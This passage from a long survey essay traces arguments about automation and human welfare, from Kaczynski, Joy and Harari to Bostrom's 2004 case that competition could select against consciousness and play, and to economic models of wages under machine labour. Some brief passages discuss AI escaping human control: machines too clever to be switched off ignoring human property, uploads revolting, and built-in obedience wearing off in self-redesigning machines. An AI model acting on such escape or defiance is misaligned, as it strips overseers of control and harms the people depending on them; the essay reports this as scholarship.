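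In the second branch, a few humans stay in control. An ordinary person may control his own car or computer, but a tiny elite controls the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already true, but expected that better techniques would give the elite more control over everyone else, and that the elite would no longer need other people's work. The majority would become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them, while a more humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would instead look after everyone, provide wholesome hobbies, and give "treatment" to anyone who was dissatisfied. People would still need to pursue goals that take effort, which Kaczynski called the "power process", so the elite would have to engineer people to remove this need or divert it into something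 harmless. People engineered in this way might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

This branch is one of the clearest early statements of the problem because the machines are fully controllable, so the outcome depends on the character of the people in charge. Yet Kaczynski wrote as if the elite were a single body with one policy, which is closer to a singleton than to a world of competing owners. With many owners, a generous majority might restrain a ruthless few. But competition could also make owners less generous, because an owner who supports a million people has less to spend on machines than a rival who supports none. Most people could then lose their support even if no owner wanted to harm them.

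He also moved too quickly from calling people "superfluous" to calling them a "burden". If machines make almost everything cheaply, feeding the people they replaced may cost the owners very little. The owners would then have less reason to exterminate those people, though the low cost alone would not make them generous. Feeding people would cost much more if companies bid up the price of land and energy, as Moravec described.

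Joy treated the passage as a case of unintended consequences and did not analyse either branch in this way. Most of his article is about self-replicating technologies, which he feared would let small groups cause mass destruction. His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Neither branch would begin if nobody built the machines. His chief example was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed that convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. Joy knew that compliance would be even harder to check for technologies with commercial uses, and accepted that checking it would require giving up some privacy and trade secrecy. He offered no solution for countries that refused to take part.

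Daily life under Kaczynski's third kind of elite would be almost the same as in Moravec's retirement plan. Kaczynski thought people would find it unbearable without effort and purpose, while Moravec thought it would feel quite natural to a species that evolved to gather berries for an afternoon and then rest. They also disagreed about who would set the terms. In Kaczynski's version, people could only hope that the elite stayed kind. Moravec assumed that a majority would still get its way after the economy stopped needing it, so his retirees could vote for a larger pension.

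### Harari on usefulness

The historian Yuval Noah Harari questioned that assumption in *Homo Deus* (2016), arguing that political and economic systems came to value ordinary people largely for their usefulness. In the twentieth century, he said in Edge's *Death Is Optional*, every human being was valuable "as a soldier in the trenches and as a worker in the factory". If algorithms become better soldiers and workers, governments and employers may lose their reason to care about ordinary people.

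Harari's argument does not require the algorithms to rebel or to have wishes of their own. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, Harari (2017) called them "highly intelligent non-conscious algorithms" that could do almost everything better than humans. He conceded that new jobs have always replaced those lost to machines, but argued that this happened only because there was always something else that people did better, which no law of nature guarantees. He was more cautious about where this leads, and in a talk that Smith (2016) reports in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, he called such a division of humanity "a distant possibility".

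One of Harari's main historical examples is public health. As an interviewer summarised it in Nextgov's *The Post-Human World* (2017), France, Germany and Japan offered their citizens free health care at the end of the nineteenth century to strengthen their armies and industries. Harari added that the most advanced armies already need fewer people, and asked, "What if the government loses the motivation to help the masses?"

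The summary is too simple. Germany's 1883 law created compulsory health insurance, mainly for industrial workers, who paid about two-thirds of the contributions themselves. France's 1893 law gave free treatment to the poor. Japan passed its first national health insurance law in 1922. Still, there is good evidence for the military motive. The poor health of recruits for the Boer War alarmed British politicians and helped bring in school meals and medical inspections for children. Japan's army, worried about the physical condition of its conscripts, pressed for the health ministry that the government founded in 1938.

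Taxation provides some of the best evidence for a link with war. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries. They found that mass mobilisation led to heavy taxes on the rich, above all in the First World War, and that giving more people the vote did not do so by itself. This fits Harari's timing, but their explanation differs from his. They argue that governments were conscripting ordinary men while many of the rich stayed at home and profited, so the public came to see higher taxes on wealth as fair compensation. On this account, people gained because they had sacrificed and could demand something in return, whether or not governments saw them as assets worth maintaining.

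The history of the vote fits Harari's argument less well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave way because they feared revolution. A promise to share wealth would not have calmed the crowds, because the elite could break it once the crowds went home. The vote gave people a lasting way to enforce it. Women's suffrage is a further problem for Harari. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Finland did so in 1906, without conscripting them or fighting a total war. French women worked in arms factories throughout the First World War, but the Senate rejected women's suffrage in 1922 and they did not get the vote until 1944.

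People have often been useful without gaining rights. The planters of the American South depended on the people they enslaved. The Soviet Union needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, but for most of its history they could vote for only one candidate. Welfare has also gone to people who were of little use to armies or factories. Germany's first state old-age pensions, introduced in 1889, began at age 70, as did Britain's in 1909. Harari could reply that the prospect of a pension keeps younger workers loyal, and Bismarck did hope that social insurance would draw German workers away from socialism, but this would make usefulness only one motive among several.

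These other causes protect people less against automation than they first appear to. A crowd frightens an elite partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on it, and obedient machines would not refuse. If machines fight a war, citizens cannot claim compensation for having fought in it. Kulveit and colleagues made the state's declining need for its citizens central to their 2025 argument. Causes that do not depend on bargaining power, such as moral conviction and the habit of treating existing rights as settled, might last longer, but historians have had little chance to observe them working alone.

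The closest tests of Harari's argument so far come from countries that stopped conscripting soldiers, but they are partial because those countries still needed workers and taxpayers. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, France ended compulsory service in 2001 and Germany suspended it in 2011. Their governments did not then dismantle public health care or pensions, and France remains one of the world's heaviest spenders on welfare. The military half of Harari's argument therefore seems weak on its own, at least over a few decades.

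Oil states come closer to not needing their people, because their governments can raise much of their money without taxing or employing most citizens. The Gulf monarchies, which Moravec used as an example, have spent heavily on their people. Equatorial Guinea began producing oil on a large scale in the 1990s and became one of the richest countries in Africa per head, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family grew very rich.

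## Bostrom's 2004 argument that competition could select against everything we value

Somebody does well in each of the futures described so far, whether a rich elite, Moravec's robots or Hanson's badly paid copies, who at least think their lives are worth living. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, raised the possibility that competition would leave nobody doing well, because the winners might feel nothing or experience only work.

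Bostrom had circulated a draft in 2001, and he outlined the argument in an appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002). That paper surveys threats that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom called the sudden extinctions "bangs" and used "whimper" for a slower process in which a civilisation far more capable than ours arises but gradually evolves until nothing, or almost nothing, we value remains. He thought this might take a very long time but might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so decisions made fairly soon could settle the outcome.

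### Why past progress proves little

In his 2004 paper, Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, evolution has produced consciousness, language and reason, and cultural and technological change has since made lives longer and richer, so we can trust this progress to continue.

One objection is that we may have been lucky. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it appears, before anyone evolves who could wonder about it. Any observers would live on the other planets and could look back on a long record of success. We would see that record whether the odds of success had been excellent or terrible, so we can learn little about the odds from it.

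Bostrom relied more on a different objection. Even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the traits that helped our ancestors reproduce may not help anyone do so in the future. He thought there was no strong reason either to believe that these traits would stop helping or to rule it out, and that the Panglossian view makes people much too confident.

### Minds that hire out their thinking

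Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" begin as uploads who make many copies of themselves, much as in Hanson's essay. Researchers then learn to isolate single abilities in a copied brain and connect them to parts of other copied brains, and firms start selling time on these modules. Suppose Ada, the uploaded lawyer from the earlier illustration, hires an arithmetic module because it does her accounts more cheaply than she can. Later she hires a language module to draft her contracts, and eventually an executive module, which scans her goals and runs her affairs better than she did. Each purchase saves her money, so an upload who insists on doing her own sums must charge more than Ada does. Such holdouts, whom Bostrom compared to people who knit their own cardigans, enjoy the work but lose business to uploads who outsource it.

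After enough of these purchases, Ada has very little left to do. The business carries on as a bundle of hired parts, and perhaps neither the parts nor the bundle can feel anything. Bostrom pointed out that we already live with complex things of this kind, such as companies. Most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff, and they will close a useless one without worrying about its feelings. A world made entirely of such bundles could be far richer and cleverer than ours, but Bostrom called it "an uninhabited society" because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided that the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

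This could happen even if every module did exactly what its customer paid for. How far the outsourcing would go depends partly on the cost of connecting the parts. Bostrom cited a 1937 paper by the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that firms employ people, instead of buying every service on the market, because finding suppliers and agreeing contracts is expensive. Minds might keep their abilities together for the same reason. If a mathematics module works well only with a language module built to fit it, the cheapest arrangement might be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom accepted this possibility but saw no reason to count on it. Human brains cannot copy their own parts or send large amounts of data directly to other brains, and the best design under those limits may not be the best for minds without them.

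It is also unclear whether a mind would work any better without feelings. People debated this on a mailing list in October 2004, just after Bostrom announced the finished essay there. Jeff Medina thought nobody would gain by removing experience from a mind, since blind people are not fitter than sighted ones. Michael Wilson, in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that human-style subjectivity is a source of error, and that an agent designed without it would achieve its goals far more efficiently on the same hardware. Medina's example doesn't quite fit, because a blind person lacks information as well as an experience, while Bostrom's modules would lack only the experience. But Wilson had no evidence for his claim either.

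### Workers without play

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", everyone stays conscious but has nothing to enjoy. Humans like jokes, games, music, friendship and raising children because, in our ancestors' conditions, people who liked these things left more descendants. In a future economy, the minds that spread fastest might be those that work nonstop on dull tasks to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

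Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a form of advertising. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, because only a healthy bird can carry it. Wit, dancing and lavish parties may work similarly among humans. But many such displays exist to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Better ways of proving one's qualities may also become available. A bank deciding on a loan already looks at the applicant's financial statements, not her watch. Ada might once have impressed clients with her wit, which suggests a quick mind. If an auditor can inspect her mind directly and certify that it is quick, the hours she spends being witty no longer earn her anything.

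Even if costly displays survived, they might not be worth having. Bostrom mentioned the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

These arguments remove one reason to expect play to last, but there are others. Hanson thought leisure would survive wherever it raised productivity enough to make up for the time it took, which might happen in work that requires invention. That would protect only as much play as the work needed, and only as long as no drug or edit to the mind could do the same job with fewer resources.

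### Losing everything, or only a share

Bostrom called those who remain conscious and keep their interests and hobbies "eudaemonic agents", from a Greek word for flourishing. Their competitors might take their resources until they die out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents might keep all they have, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

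A group's share of wealth can shrink even if nobody robs or attacks it and its members are as skilled as everyone else. Suppose that everyone owns obedient machines, which earn their owners 3% a year. One group starts with 99% of all wealth and spends 2% of what it has each year on music, gardens and long lunches, so its wealth grows by 1% a year. The other group starts with 1% of all wealth, spends 1% of what it has each year, and grows by 2%. With continuous compounding, the second group's wealth relative to the first's grows by a factor of *e*^(0.01*t*) over *t* years. The two groups are equally rich when this factor reaches 99, after ln 99 ÷ 0.01, or about 460, years. By then, the first group is 99 times as rich as it was at the start. After another 460 years, it is 9,801 times as rich as at the start but owns only 1% of all wealth.

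Whether the group has lost anything depends on what it wants. If it wants manufactured goods, it has done very well. But the amount of land on Earth is fixed, so if land prices have risen as fast as total wealth, 1% of the wealth buys about 1% of the land. Moravec foresaw this problem for people bidding against robot companies for fields. The group may also have much less say over laws, if money buys political influence. Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, wrote that people may reasonably decline to compete, but must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

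Bostrom judged in 2004 that even this milder outcome would be a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would use up matter and sunlight that could have supported better lives. Two years earlier he had been less definite, writing that it would count as a whimper only if enough potential went to waste. The stronger judgement depends on caring how many good lives the universe eventually contains. Someone who, like Hughes, cares only about people who already exist would have less reason to regret a future where those people keep all their property and grow richer.

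### Why property might not be enough

Anyone who values a life with music and friends can spend her own money on it. Governments do not normally tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves, and it isn't obvious why they would need to start. Bostrom gave three reasons why private spending might fail.

Courts and police may not protect everyone's property. Powerful fitness-maximisers could seize what others own, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them. Either side could steal from the other, but Bostrom expected the more productive side to gain more. Property law also doesn't cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as other solar systems, which would go to whoever reached them first.

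Another reason is that the owners' values may change. Suppose 1% of the eudaemonic agents in each generation turn into, or are replaced by, single-minded competitors, and none turn back. After 100 generations about 37% remain, and after 500 generations fewer than 1% do. If copies make new copies every month, 500 generations take less than 42 years. Software can check a copy against its original, so random copying errors need not cause these changes. But minds also change by learning, adding new abilities and combining, and nobody can foresee all the results. Bostrom suggested a "safety pact", in which an upload lets a trusted friend, or an earlier copy of itself, undo any change the upload would not have approved of beforehand.

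He did not think such precautions could keep fitness-maximisers from appearing at all. Preventing them might require a society so static that it banned experiment and self-improvement. Prevention would also come too late, because some people already alive would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he saw no ethical way of removing them.

His remaining reason is the free-rider problem. Suppose a million people each want happy, playful beings to exist in the distant future, and a $10 million fund could ensure it. Each would willingly pay $10 if that guaranteed the result. But one contribution makes almost no difference, so each person spends the $10 on something else and the fund never starts. This explains why people might neglect a distant future they all care about, but not why anyone would give up their own enjoyment, since the person who pays for a concert gets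 to hear it. The threat to people's own way of life comes from the other two failures. Of those, changing values seem harder to prevent, because better policing would not help.

### Taxes, and who could keep them

Bostrom thought a government ban on outsourcing would waste money, since many tasks are best done that way. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the illustration above, an annual tax of 1% on the faster group's wealth would hold the shares at 99 and 1 indefinitely. He did not want to eliminate the other agents, many of which would be harmless or useful. If robots that own property but feel nothing added enough to total wealth, eudaemonic agents could be better off even with a smaller share.

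But a country with this tax grows more slowly than one without it. Selection then operates between countries instead of between individuals, and the untaxed country eventually dominates. A government that foresees this has a reason to drop the tax straight away. Moravec's plan had a similar weakness, because robot companies could move to whichever tribe taxed them least. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it has no competitors to overtake it.

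A singleton that spread through space would also have to keep its distant colonies from becoming competitors. Bostrom proposed giving every colonising machine a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that any machines it builds must share that desire. Moravec wanted to give his robot companies much the same desire, but expected it to wear off once their research divisions in space began to redesign themselves. Bostrom argued that the singleton could guard against this by demanding stricter checks as technology improved, and by putting off colonising space until it knew how to make the desire last.

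### Whether history supports the premise

This argument assumes that competition will become so fierce that even small indulgences are a disadvantage. Competition is not that fierce for most people in rich countries today. In a later paper, *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom noted that the world's population was growing by just over 1% a year, while its economy had grown by about 3% a year over the previous three decades.

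Some historians doubt that Malthus's reasoning describes even the pre-industrial past very well. In *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, the Roman historian Bret Devereaux accepts that exponential population growth must eventually outrun resources, but argues that this point was usually too far off to matter. Farming populations grew slowly, and a plague, an invasion or a better way of growing food tended to arrive before they reached the limit. The world's population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which suggests it was not stuck at a ceiling. As countries became richer and better educated, their people chose to have fewer children, and Devereaux cites an expected peak of around 10.5 billion people later this century.

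Bostrom replied that uploads could be copied much faster than humans reproduce. A human population growing at 1% a year takes about 700 years to double ten times, which leaves plenty of time for inventions and disasters. A population of uploads that doubled every week would take ten weeks. Bostrom added that a government which guaranteed every upload a minimum income, while letting them copy freely, would soon go bankrupt however fast its economy grew. He thought people choose smaller families because our tastes have not yet caught up with modern conditions, and that selection would favour those who want more descendants. His reply answers the objection about timing, provided that uploads or something like them ever exist and nobody limits their copying.

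Devereaux also argues that two societies may both be at their Malthusian limit while life is better in one of them, because some comforts need not lead to more births or fewer. Two peasants may eat the same 3,000 calories, while one has a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct and the other has a thatched hut and a well. This point is harder to answer by citing faster copying. Some pleasures, perhaps including cheerfulness at work, might survive among uploads in the same way if they used almost no computing time. An evening with friends could not, because another copy could use the same hardware to earn money.

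### Alternatives to a singleton, and its dangers

Bostrom considered one way in which eudaemonic agents might survive without anyone planning it. If war broke out over resources, the fitness-maximisers need not all be on one side. Agents can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they had permanently bound themselves to one, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. While the outcome was still in doubt, each side would have a reason to offer good terms to anyone who might join it. Eudaemonic agents on the winning side would then be permanently safe, since their allies could not turn on them. Bostrom called this a costly and risky detour, because the winning alliance would amount to a singleton, which the world could have formed without the war.

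In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi agrees that competition can lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could feed larger populations and so win fights over land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the hunter-gatherers they displaced. But he does not think a world government is the only possible protection.

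Several powers might co-operate without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and each moved along one spot every day. They policed the system themselves. States have also co-operated to control the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Cheating would be harder to detect where the rules concern software. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to hide a flaw in an innocent-looking program for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program could mistake an object containing very little fissile material for a warhead, so a country could have taken credit for destroying weapons it had kept. Bostrom counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so he and Assadi differ less on this point than they seem to.

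Assadi's other alternative departs from Bostrom's argument. If defence becomes much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors and live as it likes, as the Andaman Islanders did before ships could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. People who want to live well could therefore compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, and only then enjoy themselves. They would have to keep their values intact through a very long period of self-denial, when Bostrom's worry about changing values applies most strongly. Paul Christiano is more hopeful. He argues that selection favours patient people who care about the long run, so the future will probably be good. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes all three premises of his argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

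Assadi offers no probability of his own, but shows how to calculate a minimum for the chance of a future that nobody chose. Suppose someone thinks a world government has a 50% chance, strong co-operation has a 50% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence has a 50% chance if there is neither. If nothing else could hold competition back, they should put the chance of a future that nobody chose at 12.5% or more.

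The remedy, a singleton, could turn out worse than the problem. Bostrom had listed a repressive world regime as an existential risk in 2002, and he repeated the warning at the end of the 2004 paper. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, pointed out that totalitarian rulers in a world with no rival states would have no direct evidence of a better way of life. Yet the same lack of rivals would let Bostrom's singleton protect music and friendship. Bostrom also thought that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable, and a tyrant could use those tools just as well. He did not recommend creating a singleton, and treated the question of what to do now as separate.

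## Economists' models of wages and ownership when machines replace labour

Moravec's pension and Bostrom's subsidy for minds that still enjoy themselves both assume that machines could make a society far richer while leaving most people unable to earn a living. It isn't obvious that both can happen at once, because wages have mostly risen over two centuries of mechanization. From the late 1990s, a few economists built models to work out under what conditions wages would stop rising with mechanization, who would collect the gains, and whether a government could redistribute some of them.

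### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can take the other's place. Trammell illustrates this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* with hammers and hands. A person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers pile up, each hammer is worth less and each pair of hands is worth more. Investment has usually raised wages in this way. If hammers could swing themselves, their owners would not need hands, and the thousandth hammer might be worth as much as the first.

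Economists measure how easily machines can replace workers with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, and two identical brands of nail have an infinite one. An input that becomes more plentiful earns a growing share of total income if the elasticity is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

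Machines can complement labour for a long time and then become a substitute for it. Better carriages made horses more useful, until cars replaced the horses. Hanson tried to capture both stages for human workers in a single model.

### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's 1994 essay had described wage competition among copied minds in words. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he announced a formal version that covered designed AI as well as uploads. The full model, in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, begins with a standard equation for output:

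*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ

*Y* is what the economy produces in a year, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents determine how much output rises with each input. Hanson set α, the exponent on labour, at 0.25, so 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output. Because the terms are multiplied together, more computers make each worker more productive, which makes ordinary computers complements to labour.

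A second equation, *L* = *H* + *U*, represents substitution, where *H* is human labour and *U* is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do human work. Because the terms are added here, such a machine counts as another worker.

In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, α*Y*/*L*. While intelligent machines cost too much to build, *U* is zero and the wage is α*Y*/*H*, a fixed fraction of output per person. Anything that raises output, including cheaper computers, then raises wages in proportion.

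Suppose the hardware for one machine worker costs $100,000, interest is 10% a year, and hardware prices halve every two years. In the first year, an investor who buys the hardware gives up $10,000 in interest and loses roughly $30,000 in resale value, so the machine must earn about $40,000. If human workers earn less than that, nobody builds one. Once the yearly cost of a machine worker drops to the human wage, investors build more and more of them, and the wage cannot stay above that cost. The wage then falls with the price of hardware. Faster growth would probably raise interest rates and delay the fall, but a single rise in rates would not prevent it.

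Growth speeds up at the same point. Write *a* for the growth of general technology, *n* for human population growth and *d* for the rate at which computer prices fall. The economy's growth rate is then:

- before machine workers: (*a* + α*n* + γ*d*) / (1 − β − γ)
- with machine workers: (*a* + (α + γ)*d*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Labour's weight, α, now applies to the rapid fall in computer prices instead of slow human population growth. The divisor is also smaller, because the economy can now produce more workers. Hanson set β at 0.5, γ at 0.02, *a* at 1% and *n* at 1.5%. If computer prices halve every two years, *d* is about 34.7%, continuously compounded. The economy then grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and by 45% a year with them, doubling every 18 months. On these figures, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months.

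The effect on a particular person depends on what she owns. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year when the new phase begins and has another $2,000 a year to spend from investments, after reinvesting enough to keep her share of the economy constant. At first her wage falls faster than her other income rises, so her spending money drops to about $21,500 in the fourth year. It returns to its starting level after six and a half years, and after ten years it is about $182,000, of which only $1,250 is wages. A neighbour with the same job and no investments has only the $1,250. Keeping a constant share is hard, since the woman's holdings must grow by 45% a year, which probably means reinvesting most of what they earn.

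Hanson allowed for one exception, in which some jobs remain exclusively human. People might pay extra for a human waiter, for example, because being served by a real person carries status. If such jobs kept an exponent of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would again rise along with total output.

The exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.77, so doubling labour, computers and all other capital less than doubles output. Production must therefore also depend on some other scarce input, perhaps land, though Hanson did not name it or say who would own it. Much of the later disagreement about wages concerns this unnamed input. He also cited his earlier projection, which put the median date for a shift to such rapid growth at about 2025, though the world economy grew by only about 3% that year.

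### The border between human and machine jobs

In the simple model, machines go from doing no human jobs to doing all of them equally well. Hanson's next version ranks all jobs from 0 to 1 by how much better humans are at them than machines are. At any moment, computers do every job below a border job, *b*, and humans do every job above it. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up.

The wage now equals the yearly cost of a computer times the number of computers one person is worth in the border job. Suppose a computer costs $4,000 a year and a person at the border does the work of ten, so the wage is $40,000. Two years later a computer costs $2,000. If people have moved to jobs in which each is worth 30 computers, the wage has risen to $60,000. If each is worth only 15, it has fallen to $30,000. To keep wages from falling, people have to keep moving to jobs where their advantage over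 computers is greater. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and grows quickly enough towards the top of the range, wages could go on rising.

The change could be rapid. Hanson supposed that the human advantage is three times greater in the job three-quarters of the way along the line than in the job a quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all job types to three-quarters in about four years. By his equations, wages fall by only about a quarter over that time, while output per person more than doubles. A government that watched only wages might notice little unusual until most of the jobs had gone.

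Hanson acknowledged that he had left out new kinds of jobs. In his model, these would help wages only if people had a large advantage over computers in the new work as well.

### Sachs and Kotlikoff on the young and the old

Hanson assumed that investors would always supply the capital. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, asked where the savings would come from if machines cut savers' pay.

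Everyone in their model lives for two periods. The young own nothing and do unskilled work. They spend half their pay and invest the rest in machines and in their own skills, which support them in old age. Unskilled workers and machines together make an intermediate product, *N*, and skilled older workers turn it into final goods. In their worked example, *N* = *L* + *uM*, where *u* is how good the machines are. As in Hanson's model, the plus sign makes machines and unskilled workers perfect substitutes.

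Then *u* unexpectedly rises from 1 to 10. Output almost triples at first, from 18.1 to 51.9, and the old, who own the machines and the skills, collect the gain. The wage of the young falls from 5.10 to 2.53. They save half their pay, so their savings also halve, and the next generation starts work in an economy with fewer machines and less skill. The wage then falls to 2.03 and stays there. Output settles at 22.7, a quarter higher than before the improvement, yet Sachs and Kotlikoff count every generation after the one that collected the gain as worse off.

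The table below gives their welfare figures and the spending they imply. In their example, welfare equals the geometric mean of spending in youth and in old age (the square root of their product).

| | Before the change | Old when machines improve | Young when machines improve | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending when young | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Spending when old | 13.0 | 49.4 | 25.7 | 20.6 |
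| Welfare, no policy | 5.76 | 11.22 | 5.70 | 4.58 |
| Welfare, with levy and transfers | 5.76 | 10.48 | 19.32 | about 16.4 |

The "misery" of the title is therefore a poor youth followed by a richer old age than anyone had before. Whether that makes a worse life depends on how heavily one counts youth. Sachs and Kotlikoff weight the two halves of life equally. If youth had less than a third of the weight and the other numbers were unchanged, later generations would be slightly better off. The weighting does not affect the squeeze on young people's savings.

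The remedy is a one-off levy. When the machines improve, the government takes 0.25 of the 1.13 units of machinery that the old own. It keeps this stake, reinvests enough of the income each period to maintain it, and pays the rest to the young. Later generations each receive a little over 5, about as much as the entire wage before the change. Even the old who pay the levy are much better off than if the machines had never improved.

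The levy works partly because nobody expects it. If the old had expected it, they could have spent the money or put more of it into their own education, which the government cannot confiscate. The levy also leaves them worse off, so they would have a reason to vote against it, and many of the people it helps have not been born yet.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, examined how far the result depends on the model's assumptions. A rise in robot productivity is more likely to hurt the young and later generations when people save little. In some versions of the model, small improvements leave later generations worse off but large ones leave them better off, so a country might have to go through losses before it saw gains.

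### When winners can compensate losers

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, give more general conditions under which everyone can gain from a machine that replaces workers. They start by imagining an insurance market in which people buy cover before knowing whether they will be workers or inventors. Inventors who got rich would then owe large payments to workers who lost their jobs, so redistribution after the event would only reproduce what people would have agreed to beforehand. In practice, no one can buy this insurance, because the policy would have to predate the idea of AI. Once people can describe the danger, the premium already reflects it.

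They then add machine workers, *M*, to human workers, *H*, in the equation *Y* = *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings. Suppose a firm adds one machine worker to an economy of 1,000 workers who earn $50,000 each, lowering everyone's pay by $20. The workers lose $20,000 in total, and the owners of existing capital gain exactly that amount because their buildings are now slightly scarcer relative to labour. The new machine also adds $50,000 of output, which goes to its owner. A government can take the $20,000 from the owners of existing capital and return it to the workers without discouraging anyone from building, since the buildings already exist. In practice, it would have to distinguish old capital from new.

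If people can build more of everything that production requires, the supply of buildings eventually catches up with the number of machine workers, and the human wage may return to its original level. Labour's share of total income still tends to zero, because the economy keeps growing while the wage does not. Workers do worse if production also needs something that nobody can make, such as land. Machine workers then multiply until land limits production, real wages fall, and the gains go to landowners. Even if production needs no land, workers may suffer because their own spending depends on it. For example, rich people could take the homes near a city centre and leave workers with longer commutes.

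Land is also the easiest thing to tax, because a tax doesn't reduce its supply. In theory, then, workers are easiest to compensate when they would otherwise lose most.

Korinek and Stiglitz also described ways in which compensating the people who lose from an invention could fail. Taxes might reduce output so much that too little is left to compensate them, or markets might work so badly that the invention makes everyone poorer. They explain the Great Depression partly in this way, arguing that better farming methods drove down crop prices, farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and they stopped buying what city workers made. A worker whose output is worth less than her food and rent may find no job at any wage, because pay equal to what she produced would not keep her fit to work.

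The winners may also refuse to share their gains. Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out that employers during the industrial revolution had an interest in public education because they needed skilled workers. Clever machines could remove that interest. Inventors as a group would be wise to share their gains before workers turned against them, but a single inventor adds little to inequality across the economy and so has little reason to share. Inventors might instead spend their money on lobbying against taxes.

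### Priced out of land and energy

In their last section, Korinek and Stiglitz considered what would happen if humans did not or could not own advanced AI, and the machines earned and spent for themselves. At first people gain from trade, because the machines mostly want things that people do not, such as silicon, and produce a great deal that people like. But machines become cheaper to reproduce and humans do not. As the machines multiply, they outbid people for land and energy, much as Moravec's robot companies would. The human population could then shrink without famine, because couples facing high home prices may decide to have too few children to replace themselves.

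They propose protecting people with a kind of human "reservation". People start out owning some of the scarce land and energy, and a law would forbid them to sell it to machines. Without the law, they would be tempted to sell, because machines could earn more from the land and so offer a higher price, and because people may be less patient than machines. Alternatively, a government could pay everyone an income and regularly adjust it to the price of these necessities.

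Although no one controls these machines, the scenario seems relevant to the puzzle about obedient ones, because the bidding would look much the same if a few thousand people owned all the machines and told them to build solar farms. The difference is that a government could then tax the owners to support everyone else, much as Moravec proposed.

### What the models take for granted

In all these models investors collect what the machines earn. Hanson noted that investors might own the machines or lend to free machines that repay their debts, and his equations give the same wages either way. In his 1994 essay he had thought that whether uploads were owned or free might determine whether they revolted, but the equations do not include revolts, theft or default.

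Korinek and Stiglitz dealt with this mainly in footnotes. Humans might be able to keep owning machines that are only somewhat smarter than them, because they could still threaten to switch the machines off. If the gap were much wider, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. The reservation also works only if the machines respect people's title to the land, so it needs a state strong enough to stop people from selling land to the machines and to stop the machines from taking it.

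Each remedy also requires a government that is able and willing to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz say a full analysis of the politics is beyond the scope of their paper, and Sachs and Kotlikoff assume the government imposes its levy. This is normal in economics, and it lets them show that there would be enough money to compensate everyone, but we learn little about whether anyone would receive it. A single country might also drive the machines' owners away by taxing them, as Moravec's tribes could drive away robot companies. Trammell concludes that only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could reliably keep inequality from becoming extreme.

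### Whether wages must fall, or only labour's share

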